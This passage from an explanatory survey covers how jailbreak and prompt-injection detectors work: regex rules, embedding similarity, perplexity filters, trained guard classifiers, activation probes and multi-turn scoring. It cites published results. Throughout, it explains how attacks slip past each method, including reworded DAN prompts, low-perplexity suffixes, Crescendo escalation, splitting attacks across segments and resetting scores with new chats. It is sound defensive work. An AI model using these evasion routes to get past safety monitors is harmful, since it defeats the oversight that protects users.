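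The newest models resist attacks even better on some of the most dangerous subjects. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses private sets of single-turn and multi-turn attacks, drawn from public competitions, and reports the chance that one attempt succeeds. In November 2026, the chance for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. The tracker combines both kinds of attack, so the multi-turn rate alone could be higher. As in the AdvBench trials, an attacker may also succeed by trying repeatedly, even when the rate per attempt is low. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance, an attacker who made 50 would have about an even chance of at least one success, unless the provider noticed the failed attempts first.

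## How pattern rules and text classifiers are built

### Pattern rules

Looking for wording that known attacks share takes less compute than any other way of detecting an attack. A pattern rule checks whether a message contains any phrase on a list. Developers usually write these rules as regular expressions, a notation in which one line can cover many spellings of a phrase.

Suppose a developer tries to block DAN with a rule that flags any message containing "do anything now". Three users then write to the chatbot.

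| Message | Flagged? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A DAN prompt copied from a forum | Yes | Yes |
| The same prompt reworded, with a character called Max who "has no limits" | No | No |
| A student's question about why "do anything now" prompts used to work | Yes | No |

The developer could make the rule require a second stock phrase, such as an order to stay in character. The student would then get an answer, but so would an attacker who deleted either phrase. Other filters add up several signs of an attack. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) describes one that gives each message a threat score based on keywords and structure, and blocks messages that score above a set level. This filter still misses Max, whose prompt contains none of the keywords.

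Pattern rules are quick to write and add almost no delay, and a developer can see exactly why one fired. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues built LlamaFirewall, a guardrail system that Meta uses in production and that lets other developers add their own regular expressions. The main drawback of rules is upkeep, because someone has to add one for each new wording.

A language model can do some of that work. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had one write regular expressions from observed jailbreaks and revise them until they matched the attacks but few harmless prompts. The researchers tested six attack methods, including Skeleton Key, many-shot jailbreaking and Crescendo. Rules written from one example of each cut the success rate of new attacks by the same methods more than 15-fold. That is much better than the DAN example suggests, probably because automated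 attacks reuse much of their wording. The rules did noticeably worse when the researchers altered the attacks, for instance by encoding the messages in Crescendo conversations.

### Similarity search

A detector can also compare meanings instead of words. An embedding model converts a text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The developer stores the vectors of known attacks in a database. When a message arrives, the detector computes its vector and measures how close it is to the stored ones, usually by cosine similarity:

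sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the results, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If a stored attack has the vector (3, 4), a message with the vector (4, 3) scores 24/25, or 0.96, and a message with the vector (4, −3) scores 0. With a threshold of 0.9, the detector flags only the first message.

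This method would probably catch Max, because his reworded prompt means nearly the same as the original. It might also let the student's question through, since it is about DAN but doesn't ask for it. But it could wrongly flag someone setting up a fantasy adventure if their prompt is close to a stored attack, since most of the forum jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected resembled prompts for games and stories. It also finds only attacks similar to those already in the database. Each message requires one run of a small model and a lookup.

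Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns*, tried to reduce both kinds of error by storing the strategy of each attack instead of its text. A language model first summarises how a prompt works, for example that it gives the target model an amoral personality and tells it to disregard ethical rules. The system then retrieves up to five stored summaries that are similar enough to this one, and the language model uses them to decide whether the prompt is a real attack or a harmless one that uses the same devices. If none is similar enough, the model classifies the prompt without any examples.

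The researchers compared this with seven other defences, four of them from Peng and colleagues. Of those four, the table includes regular expressions and a simple classifier trained on prompt vectors. All figures are percentages.

| Method | Attack success, original prompts | Attack success, reworded prompts | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular expressions | 46.0 | 65.2 | 8.7 |
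| Classifier on prompt vectors | 36.4 | 44.7 | 12.3 |
| Strategy matching | 5.8 | 5.7 | 2.2 |

Strategy matching did best of these three on every measure. Only one of the other defences flagged fewer harmless prompts (1.9%), and attacks succeeded against it more than 70% of the time. However, the reworded prompts kept the strategies of the originals, which were already in the database, so the test doesn't show how well the method handles a new strategy. The method also needs at least two calls to a language model for every message, which removes much of the cost advantage of a similarity search. The false positive rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers chose harmless prompts that looked suspicious.

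### Perplexity filters

Some attacks don't resemble any human writing. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) is a program that adds a string of tokens, called a suffix, to the end of a harmful request. It swaps tokens in and out over hundreds of rounds and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to comply. Because the program doesn't select for readability, the suffix is usually gibberish.

A perplexity filter looks for gibberish by having a language model calculate how probable the text is:

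log PPL(X) = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here X is a text of N tokens, and p is the probability that the model gave to each token based on the tokens before it. The filter averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities and flags the text if the average is above a threshold. This average is the logarithm of the perplexity, PPL, which is easier to interpret. If the model gave every token a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity would be 50.

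A filter that measures the perplexity of a whole prompt can miss a short gibberish suffix on a long prompt, because the ordinary tokens dominate the average. If 180 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20 are followed by 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 5,000, the perplexity of the whole text is only about 35. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) therefore also tested a filter that checks the text in windows of ten tokens and flags it if any window is improbable.

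Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a list of plain harmful requests. The filter let all of those requests through by design, because it measures how unusual a text is rather than how dangerous. In tests with five small models, both versions caught nearly every GCG suffix, but the whole-prompt filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed one flagged 8.9%. Unusual phrasing and grammatical mistakes also raise perplexity. The researchers considered these false flags too frequent to justify blocking prompts outright and suggested sending flagged prompts to a further check.

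They also tried an attack designed to evade the filter by optimising its suffix for low perplexity as well as compliance. It had difficulty achieving both, and they concluded that the optimisers of the time were too weak to defeat the defence reliably. About a month later, *AutoDAN* (2023) described an attack whose suffixes had a perplexity of 12, compared with a median of 126 for normal user prompts. These suffixes are more predictable than what people usually type, so a filter strict enough to block them would also block almost everyone.

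Human-written jailbreaks have the same advantage without any optimisation, because DAN, Skeleton Key and Crescendo messages are all fluent prose. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that a perplexity filter for planted instructions also worked extremely well on unreadable strings and poorly on readable ones. It also notes that the filter may add almost no computation, since a model already computes the necessary probabilities when it processes a prompt.

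### Training a classifier

A trained classifier learns what to flag from labelled examples, so nobody has to list suspicious words, store known attacks or choose a measure of how unusual a text is. Most of the work goes into preparing the examples. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes this process in unusual detail for an open guard model.

Developers start with a written policy that defines what counts as harmful. WildGuard's policy has 13 categories under four headings: privacy, misinformation, harmful language and malicious uses. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, an ordinary classifier isn't given the policy itself and has to learn it from what the labelled examples have in common, so a vague policy leads to inconsistent labels in the classifier's training data.

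The next step is to gather attacks and harmless prompts that resemble them. If every role-play prompt in the training data is harmful, the classifier can score well by flagging all role-play. Rao and colleagues therefore extracted jailbreak tactics from real chatbot conversations, combined two to seven at a time, and applied them to both harmful and harmless requests. They also added direct questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The training set has 86,759 items, including 11,289 disguised harmful prompts and 11,411 disguised harmless ones.

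Developers of a new product may have no real attacks to train a classifier on. SecWest's *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a 2026 conference talk by Rajesh Khanna Bolloju, describes starting with invented ones. A language model writes prompts that combine many goals with framings that disguise them, and an automated judge checks the labels. The classifier then learns to predict the goal and the framing separately.

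Every example then needs a label. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the answers that their models generated and had people check a sample of 500 items. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of the human annotators on 92% of labels for harmful prompts and 95% of labels for refusals, but only 82% of labels for harmful responses. People also disagreed with each other. On a separate test set, three annotators labelled each item, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.55 for harmful prompts, 0.72 for refusals and 0.50 for harmful responses. A classifier's measured accuracy depends on such labels, so some of its apparent errors will be cases where reasonable people disagree.

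The researchers trained Mistral-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), to produce the correct labels when given a prompt and a response. They then removed parts of the data to see what each contributed, using the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Without the invented jailbreaks and their harmless counterparts, the score on disguised prompts fell from 85.5 to 77.1. Without the real conversations, the score on another test, made from real users' prompts, fell by 10.3 points, apparently because the invented data didn't fully capture how people write.

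An early version of the classifier often mislabelled answers that complied with a request but included warnings or caveats. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 write more examples of that kind and added them to the training data. The same error would matter for detecting Skeleton Key, which has the model put a warning before a harmful answer.

### Choosing a threshold and retraining

A classifier normally produces a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which the system acts. For a guard model that writes "safe" or "unsafe", the score is the probability it assigns to the word "unsafe". Developers choose the threshold using held-out data, meaning examples not used in training, because a classifier performs unrealistically well on its training examples.

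Meta's figures for Prompt Guard, a small classifier for jailbreaks and prompt injections, show why the threshold matters. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* reports that the first version scored a random attack above a random harmless prompt 98.7% of the time, and the second version did so 99.8% of the time. But with the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the first version caught 21.2% of attacks and the second caught 97.5%. The first version evidently gave a few harmless prompts very high scores, so the threshold had to be above the scores of most attacks. Meta credits the improvement to a change in training, which now penalises the model for being overconfident about harmless examples.

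Even a 1% false-positive rate can make most flags wrong when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million messages a day and one in a thousand is an attack. With the second version's rates, the classifier would catch 975 of the 1,000 attacks but also flag 9,990 harmless messages, so about 91% of its flags would be wrong. A developer might accept that if a flag only triggers a more careful check, but not if it blocks the user.

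Attackers change their methods once a classifier is in use, so developers have to retrain it. Peng and colleagues tested how few examples of an attack this retraining needs. For each attack method, they had a language model turn the observed jailbreaks into 1,000 variants aimed at different harmful requests, then retrained a guard model on these variants and harmless prompts. With one observed example per method, the attack success rate fell by an average of 99.6% for new attacks of the same kind and 93.6% for altered ones. They adjusted the threshold so that the guard would refuse harmless messages about as often as before. They acknowledge that the test on harmless messages was somewhat favourable, because those messages came from the same collection as the harmless prompts in the training data.

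Retraining also requires someone to notice the failures. Peng and colleagues assumed that a developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is harder when nobody reports it. Bolloju's system uses automated agents that keep attacking the live classifier, so it can find failures without waiting for reports. The attacks that get through and the legitimate prompts that the classifier wrongly blocks go into the next round of training once they have been verified. Verifying them takes substantial work because the agents produce many false findings, and a mislabelled failure would train the classifier to make mistakes. A new version replaces the old one only if it still catches enough attacks and its false positives stay within a set limit.

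### Attack form and harmful content

Two classifiers built by these steps can disagree completely about the same prompt if their labels describe different things. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 labels a prompt malicious if it contains an explicit attempt to override earlier instructions, whether or not the request is harmful or the attack is likely to work. Meta's Llama Guard 4 checks whether a message falls into categories of harmful content, such as violent crime, hate or weapons, and none of its default categories covers jailbreak attempts.

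A copied DAN prompt with no harmful request attached should therefore trigger Prompt Guard but not Llama Guard, while a plain question about making a nerve agent should trigger only Llama Guard. Meta presents Prompt Guard as an addition to harmful-content filters and says it can catch DAN prompts that get past other defences.

A form classifier can flag an attack before the attacker has asked for anything, as with the opening message of Skeleton Key. But it has little to detect when the attack has no special form, as with Crescendo's follow-up questions or a hacker's plain claim to own the target.

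### Four current designs

The main open guard models differ in size, in what they read and in where their policy is.

| Model | Parameters | Input | Output | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 22 or 86 million | A text of up to 512 tokens | Benign or malicious | Learned from examples |
| WildGuard | About 7 billion | A prompt and, where available, the response | Harmful prompt? Harmful response? Refusal? | Learned from examples |
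| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | A list of categories and a conversation | Safe or unsafe, with the categories violated | Learned, but editable in the input |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 or 120 billion | A written policy and the content to judge | A decision and the reasoning behind it | Read each time |

Prompt Guard 2 is the fastest. Its larger version checks 512 tokens in about 92 milliseconds on a data-centre chip. The smaller version takes about 19 but is weaker in languages other than English. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* advises developers to split longer texts into segments and check them in parallel, but an attack spread over several segments could then look harmless in each. Developers can't change Prompt Guard 2's definition of an attack without retraining it.

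WildGuard's separate refusal label is mainly useful for testing. If a model responds to the question about the Python process with a lecture on violence, the response is harmless but doesn't help the user. A classifier that detects only harm would count it as a good result.

Developers using Llama Guard 4 supply the list of categories as part of the input and can rewrite it. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 14 default categories, including defamation, elections and specialised financial, medical or legal advice. A medical service would probably have to change the last one. Llama Guard 4 is much larger than Prompt Guard. The internet company Cloudflare, which uses Llama Guard to screen traffic, says in *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* that running it at scale without noticeable delay is a challenge.

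OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, goes furthest in this direction. The developer writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model reasons about how it applies to a message, answer or conversation. The developer can change the policy by editing the document, which helps when a new kind of harm appears and there are few examples to learn from. Policies can also cover topics other than safety. For example, a gaming forum could use the model to find posts about cheating.

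OpenAI reports two drawbacks to this flexibility: a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and the reasoning takes time and computing power. In some recent launches, the company used as much as 16% of its total computing for safety reasoning with the internal tool that gpt-oss-safeguard is based on. To reduce this load, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out messages on sensitive subjects such as biology, and sends only those to the reasoning model. The small classifiers need a low threshold for flagging messages, because the ones they miss never reach the reasoning model.

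According to OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the written reasoning can also include invented content that doesn't match the policy the model was given. A guard that follows written instructions may also follow instructions from an attacker. When OpenAI tested the smaller version as a chatbot, it resisted users' attempts to override a system message only 51.2% of the time on one test, compared with 63.9% for the model it was built from. Developers aren't meant to use it as a chatbot, though, and the test didn't measure whether an attacker could change its classifications.

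Reasoning can help a guard judge ambiguous prompts. Someone who asks how to open a locked car may be a thief or may have lost the keys, and a guard that labels the question immediately has to pick one reading. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a guard to write the strongest harmless interpretation and the strongest harmful one, then compare them before deciding. They scored the reasoning and the verdict separately because ordinary training gives every word equal weight, so the long reasoning would have outweighed the one-word verdict. They also note that earlier reasoning guards haven't consistently beaten guards that don't reason, and that writing out the reasoning slows every decision.

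### Checking the answer

Llama Guard, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard can all judge the model's answer as well as the user's request. Judging the answer avoids much of the difficulty of recognising jailbreaks, because a usable answer to a request for a poison recipe has to contain the recipe, whichever type of jailbreak was used.

*Logit-Gap Steering* (2025) illustrates this with machine-generated suffixes. An output guard blocked 52–56% of the attacks across suffix styles. The style made little difference because the guard checked only the model's output, but it still missed nearly half of the attacks.

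Jaiswal and colleagues compared input and output checks by running 74 jailbreak prompts against six small open models with five defences. The most effective defence was a second model, DeepSeek-R1, which read the question, the answer and a safety policy and decided whether the answer was harmful. This second model can double the time a user waits. The keyword filter was the least effective, and similarity search came between the two. The researchers didn't run the same prompts without a defence, so the test ranks the methods but doesn't show how much each one helped.

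Waiting for the guard is a particular problem for chatbots that display their answers word by word. If the guard checks only finished answers, the service must either hold back the text or risk showing harmful material before the guard has checked it. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, covered in the discussion of human red-teaming, check the answer while the model is still writing it.

An answer can also be hard to judge without the question. "Yes, but use twice as much" could be about flour or explosives. Llama Guard and WildGuard therefore take the user's messages as input along with the answer. These messages provide context, but they also expose the guards to the attacker's text, including any false claim about why the request is acceptable.

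Other harmful answers, such as misinformation or text in a cipher that the guard can't decode, look harmless in themselves. An attacker can also collect a procedure one innocuous step at a time, with each step in a separate answer. A guard that checks only the latest answer would then pass every step.

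## Detectors that read the model's internal state or the whole conversation

### When no single message is suspicious

A guard that checks one turn at a time can miss an attack spread over many, a problem that Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) define in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. For example, a detector that scores each turn's risk from 0 to 1 and flags scores of 0.7 or higher would miss a harmful conversation whose riskiest turn scores 0.4. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for harmless facts about a person until the answers together are enough to identify or target that person. Crescendo's gradual escalation can also keep each turn's score below the threshold.

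A detector can get more information by reading the earlier turns of the conversation or the model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally for each token. Activations may help because a model has to work out what a disguised request means before it can answer. If a model can decode a cipher that a small text filter can't, its activations should contain some trace of the decoded meaning.

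The trace may appear only once the model starts to answer. *TrajGuard* (2026) found that at the end of the prompt, the activations for jailbreaks often overlapped with those for harmless requests. The jailbreak activations then moved towards the region typical of harmful text, almost immediately in Vicuna-7B but only after more than 37 tokens in Llama-2-7B. This doesn't always happen. In the Crescendo conversations that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, the earlier turns made their probes rate a harmful answer as more harmless.

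### How an activation probe works

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini, and Anthropic also uses probes in its deployed safeguards. The simplest kind takes four steps to build.

1. Collect prompts that experts have labelled as attacks or harmless, and run the model on them.
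2. Save the activations from one layer, usually near the middle of the model. This gives a vector for each token, and averaging the vectors gives a single vector h for the prompt.
3. Fit a linear classifier, p = σ(w·h + b). Here w is a vector of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for attacks and close to 0 for harmless prompts.
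4. Use separate examples to choose a threshold τ, and flag a prompt when p is above it.

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose training gives w = (2, −1) and b = −1, and the developer sets τ to 0.7.

| Prompt | h | w·h + b | p | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | (1.5, 0.5) | 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 | 0.82 | Yes |
| Harmless | (0.5, 1) | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 0.27 | No |

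The same calculation can run while the model writes. The probe in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) averages the activations over the first few tokens of the answer. If the probe's score is above 0.5, the system stops the model and shows a refusal instead.

Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model has already computed. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, each token's vector at a given layer has 3,584 numbers, so a linear probe needs 3,584 multiplications per token, compared with roughly seven billion for the model. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model to check each prompt.

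Probes are simple to compute but harder to run on a live service. *Undercurrent* (2026) explains that a busy server processes tokens from many users' requests together and that their arrangement changes at every step, so the software has to track which activations belong to which request. The developer also has to decide whether the model should wait for the probe. If it waits, the probe can stop an answer, but this adds delay and requires a rule for what happens if the probe fails. A probe that runs in parallel adds less delay but only records what it finds.

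### Where probes fail

A probe learns whatever separates the two groups in its training data, which may not separate them in other inputs. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on several kinds of input, including prompts of up to about a million tokens that hid an attack among computer code. The table shows error rates in percent for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to act as a classifier.

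| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn security talk flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 |
| Probe, highest moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 75.4 |
| Probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 19.7 |

The averaging probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because the harmless tokens outweighed the harmful ones. Suppose the attack in the worked example is ten tokens long and appears among 990 harmless ones. The average of w·h + b is then −0.975, which gives a score of 0.27, the same as for the harmless prompt. A probe that used only the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens would still give 0.82. The researchers' version also learns which tokens to give more weight. Training on long prompts was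 another solution, but it cost 22 times as much.

Using the highest score can cause false alarms, because a long harmless conversation has many chances to produce a high score. The moving-average probe caught almost all the multi-turn attacks but flagged three quarters of the harmless conversations about security.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe on an early layer distinguished two collections of harmless prompts better than it distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it was largely detecting topics. A probe on a middle layer did detect harm, blocking 89 of 100 plain harmful requests, but it blocked none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack.

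Kramár and colleagues likewise report that their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They had more success combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The system accepted the probe's score when it was clearly high or low and sent the other 8% of prompts to Gemini. The combination made fewer errors than either detector alone, though the margins of error were wide. But as with OpenAI's small classifiers, an attack never reaches the larger model if the probe gives it a clearly low score.

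### Asking a model to grade the request

A developer can also use a language model's judgement without training a classifier. *SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) prompts a model, by default the one it protects, to grade how malicious a request is on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompt includes graded example requests to show the model how to use the scale.

SelfGrader calculates an average grade instead of using the one the model would write. It takes the model's logits (the raw scores that determine each token's probability) for the 101 possible grades, converts them to probabilities and weights each grade by its probability. The average therefore reflects cases where a model that would write "40" was almost as likely to write "80".

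The model also grades how benign the request is. Calling the average grades M for malicious and B for benign, the final score is:

S = ½M + ½(100 − B)

Suppose the model gives a 70% probability to a malicious grade of 90 and 30% to a grade of 40. M is then 75, and if B is 18, S is 78.5. SelfGrader blocks requests that score above 50, so it would block this one.

The researchers tested SelfGrader with six kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It let 2.5% of the attack prompts through and wrongly blocked 1.9% of harmless ones. The attack success rate fell from 10.0% to 0.1%, but the model already resisted most of these attacks without SelfGrader, so the 2.5% is a better measure of the detector. SelfGrader added 0.77 seconds per request.

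SelfGrader relied on both the example grades and the benign score. Without the examples, 70.3% of attacks got through. Without the benign score, it caught slightly more attacks but blocked 29.3% of harmless prompts.

SelfGrader also blocked every prompt from an attack that searched for prompt endings that would make the guard approve the request. It was weakest on harmful requests in other languages, letting 11.8% through. This may be a risk of using a model to protect itself, since the guard then has the same gaps in understanding as the model. These results all come from small open models.

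### Setting off the refusal again

In *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) test whether a small change to the prompt makes the model refuse. They argue that successful jailbreaks are fragile, because attackers usually have to revise a prompt many times before one version works. A small change should therefore make the model refuse a jailbreak that had worked, but still answer a harmless prompt, which gives it no reason to refuse.

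The detector adds noise to the embedding of one token (the vector that represents the token when it enters the model) and checks whether the model refuses. If not, it tries different noise until it gets a refusal or reaches a set number of attempts. A refusal means the prompt is probably a jailbreak.

The detector has to search for the right noise, because the strengths that cause a refusal are scattered unpredictably between weak noise, which often changes nothing, and very strong noise, which produces gibberish. In experiments, successful noise usually moved the embedding towards one of a few particular tokens, which differ between models, so the detector tries those directions first.

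On three small open models, it detected 87–100% of successful jailbreaks from four attack methods, but only 52–68% of those from AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest attack in the test. It flagged at most 2% of harmless prompts. GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons before deciding, caught a similar or larger share of the AutoDAN-Turbo attacks (65–76%) but flagged 24–38% of harmless prompts.

The researchers also let two of the attacks adapt to the defence. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate on Vicuna-13B rose from 26% to 33%, still well below its 75% without a defence. Both attacks refined their prompts until one worked, but an attacker could instead look for prompts that keep working after small changes.

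The method usually requires more computation for harmless prompts than for jailbreaks. The search can stop early when it finds a jailbreak, but for a harmless prompt it normally continues until the attempts run out, and the model must start an answer for each attempt. With 50 attempts, the detection rate reached about 90%. The method also depends on triggering a refusal, so it may not help when the last message of a conversation is harmless by itself. The main tests didn't cover that case.

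### Scoring the conversation

The most direct way to detect an attack spread over many turns is to give a guard model the full conversation, but results vary widely between guards. Mishra and colleagues tested several on three-turn conversations with human-written attacks. Qwen3Guard scored a random attack above a random harmless conversation 99.7% of the time, while a small version of Llama Guard 3 did so only 69.5% of the time.

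More context can make a guard worse. In *CONF-GUARD*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 with and without the earlier turns, setting the threshold so that it ended 5% of harmless conversations. On five of six datasets, attacks succeeded more often when the guard had the earlier turns. On one dataset, they succeeded 73.1% of the time with the earlier turns and 47.6% without them. The harmless turns may have obscured the harmful one, as the harmless tokens did for the averaging probe.

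Another approach is to score each turn and combine the scores. *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026) starts with the highest score and adds to it for repeated or varied signs of attack. Four turns in a row that each score 0.5 bring the conversation to 0.95, whereas their average would stay at 0.5 however many such turns there were. Built on pattern rules, this method caught 90.8% of attacks assembled from known jailbreak phrases and flagged 1.2% of harmless conversations, including some role-play and creative writing. It caught none of the Crescendo-style conversations, because their wording matched none of the rules.

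Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026) take their scores from the model's activations instead. Their system, *SafeDream*, combines them using a method from industrial quality control called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum:

G_t = max(0, G_(t−1) + Λ_t − κ)

G_t is the running score after turn t, starting at zero. Λ_t is the log-odds of the turn's risk r, log(r/(1 − r)), and κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. A turn riskier than this average raises the score, and a safer one lowers it, though never below zero. The system raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold A. In this invented example, κ is −2 and A is 3.

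| Turn | Risk r | Log-odds Λ | Running score G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | −2.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.20 | −1.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.40 | −0.4 | 3.4 (alarm) |

No turn has a risk above 0.40, but the turns together trigger the alarm. A single odd question in an otherwise ordinary conversation would raise the score, but the next few turns would bring it back down.

When the running score is close to the threshold, SafeDream also simulates how the conversation might continue with hostile or harmless messages. In tests with Qwen2.5-7B, its alarms came on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model first gave a harmful answer. Five guards that judged each turn separately raised theirs, on average, after the harmful answer. SafeDream wrongly flagged 6.6–8.0% of harmless conversations. Without CUSUM it warned earlier, but its false positive rate on the main dataset rose from 7.9%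 to 13.8%.

How early a detector should raise an alarm depends on what counts as a jailbreak. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that some datasets label any attempt as a jailbreak, while others label only successful ones. A detector trained on attempts will tend to stop conversations that the model would have handled safely.

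### A threshold with a guarantee

Developers usually set thresholds by testing them on held-out data, which gives no guarantee about the next attack. Conf-Guard, a method from Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, provides such a guarantee through conformal calibration, a statistical technique that works with any score. It scores each turn, with lower scores meaning more suspicious, and ends the conversation when a score is at or below the threshold. It checks each answer before the user receives it, so it can withhold the first harmful one.

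To set the threshold, the developer collects n attack conversations and labels the first harmful answer in each. For every conversation, the developer finds the lowest threshold that would have ended it in time. These values are then put in order, from lowest to highest, and the developer uses the value at position k:

k = ⌈(n + 1)γ⌉

Here γ is the share of attacks the developer wants to stop, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 attacks and γ = 0.9, k is 90, so the developer uses the 90th value.

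The guarantee comes from a ranking argument. If the next attack comes from the same source as the 99 in the calibration set, and all 100 are ordered by the threshold needed to stop them, the new one is equally likely to be in any position. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the first 90, all of which Conf-Guard stops. This holds even if the score is poor or the calibration set is small. However, with fewer than nine calibration attacks and γ = 0.9, k is larger than n, and the only safe threshold is one that ends every conversation.

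The guarantee doesn't limit how many harmless conversations a detector ends, so a detector that ended every conversation would satisfy it. For Conf-Guard, that number depends on the quality of its score, which combines a guard model's probability with a measure of how unusual the text is compared with harmless examples. The researchers tested Conf-Guard on a model instructed to comply with the attacks, so that the model's own refusals wouldn't hide the guard's failures. The table shows attack success rates when the detectors ended 5% of harmless conversations.

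| Who wrote the attacks | Best single guard model | Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| People | 56.2% | 47.2% |

Conf-Guard did only slightly better than the best guard model against machine-written attacks, and nearly half of the human-written attacks still succeeded. Lowering that figure to 19.1% meant ending 15% of harmless conversations. The human test used only 89 attacks, so these figures could be off by about ten percentage points.

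### Whether an adaptive attacker breaks the guarantee

The ranking argument requires the new attack and the calibration attacks to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. If a developer picks attackers at random from a fixed pool and lets each try anything, their conversations are exchangeable even when the attackers adapt to the model's replies.

The assumption fails if attackers change their methods after the developer sets the threshold, either because they have studied the detector or because someone has invented a new jailbreak. The guarantee then no longer applies, although the detector may still work. The researchers calibrated Conf-Guard on ten attack strategies and tested it on three others, including Crescendo. The attack success rate usually stayed within the guaranteed limit but sometimes exceeded it, for instance when Prompt Guard 2 supplied the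 score.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers one conversation at a time, so it doesn't limit the chance that someone who keeps trying will eventually succeed. An attacker who finds a conversation that works could also share it.

### What it costs to watch a conversation

Checking the full history after every turn takes much more computation than checking each turn once. In a conversation of 20 exchanges with 500 tokens each, a guard that starts from the beginning each time processes 105,000 tokens instead of 10,000. A running score avoids most of this extra computation because the system only has to store and update the score.

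A detector can score a whole conversation without storing anything, because chat software usually sends the earlier messages with each new request. But an attacker can reset that score by opening a new chat. To connect separate chats, the provider has to store users' scores or messages, and the messages may include private conversations about health or legal problems.

False positives also build up in long conversations. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns, and the errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations. The risk is higher for people whose work involves sensitive subjects, such as security engineers, because their conversations can resemble an attack from start to finish. Mishra and colleagues suggest responding to an alarm with a warning or a stricter policy for the rest of the conversation, which would do less harm to an honest user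 than ending it.

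## What benchmark tests of detectors show

### How a test runs

A benchmark test runs a detector on a fixed set of attacks and a fixed set of harmless prompts, and counts how many of each the detector flags. Researchers can produce the attacks in bulk. *DecipherGuard* (2025) took 1,879 unsafe prompts, disguised each in ten ways to get 18,790 jailbreak prompts, and ran both the original and disguised prompts through four guardrails, including Llama Guard and a perplexity filter.

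Some tests also pass the prompts to a model and have a judge (a person or another model) decide whether the answer is harmful. This measures the detector and the model together, which can hide a poor detector. When Zhang and colleagues tested SelfGrader, they sent 1,000 jailbreak prompts from forums to Qwen3.5-9B. Llama Guard let 56% through and a perplexity filter let them all through, yet the attack success rate was zero in both cases because the prompts didn't work on that model even without a detector.

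A detection rate can also be misleading. QGuard, another guard in those tests, caught every attack in the main comparison but also flagged every harmless prompt.

### Rare attacks and false positives

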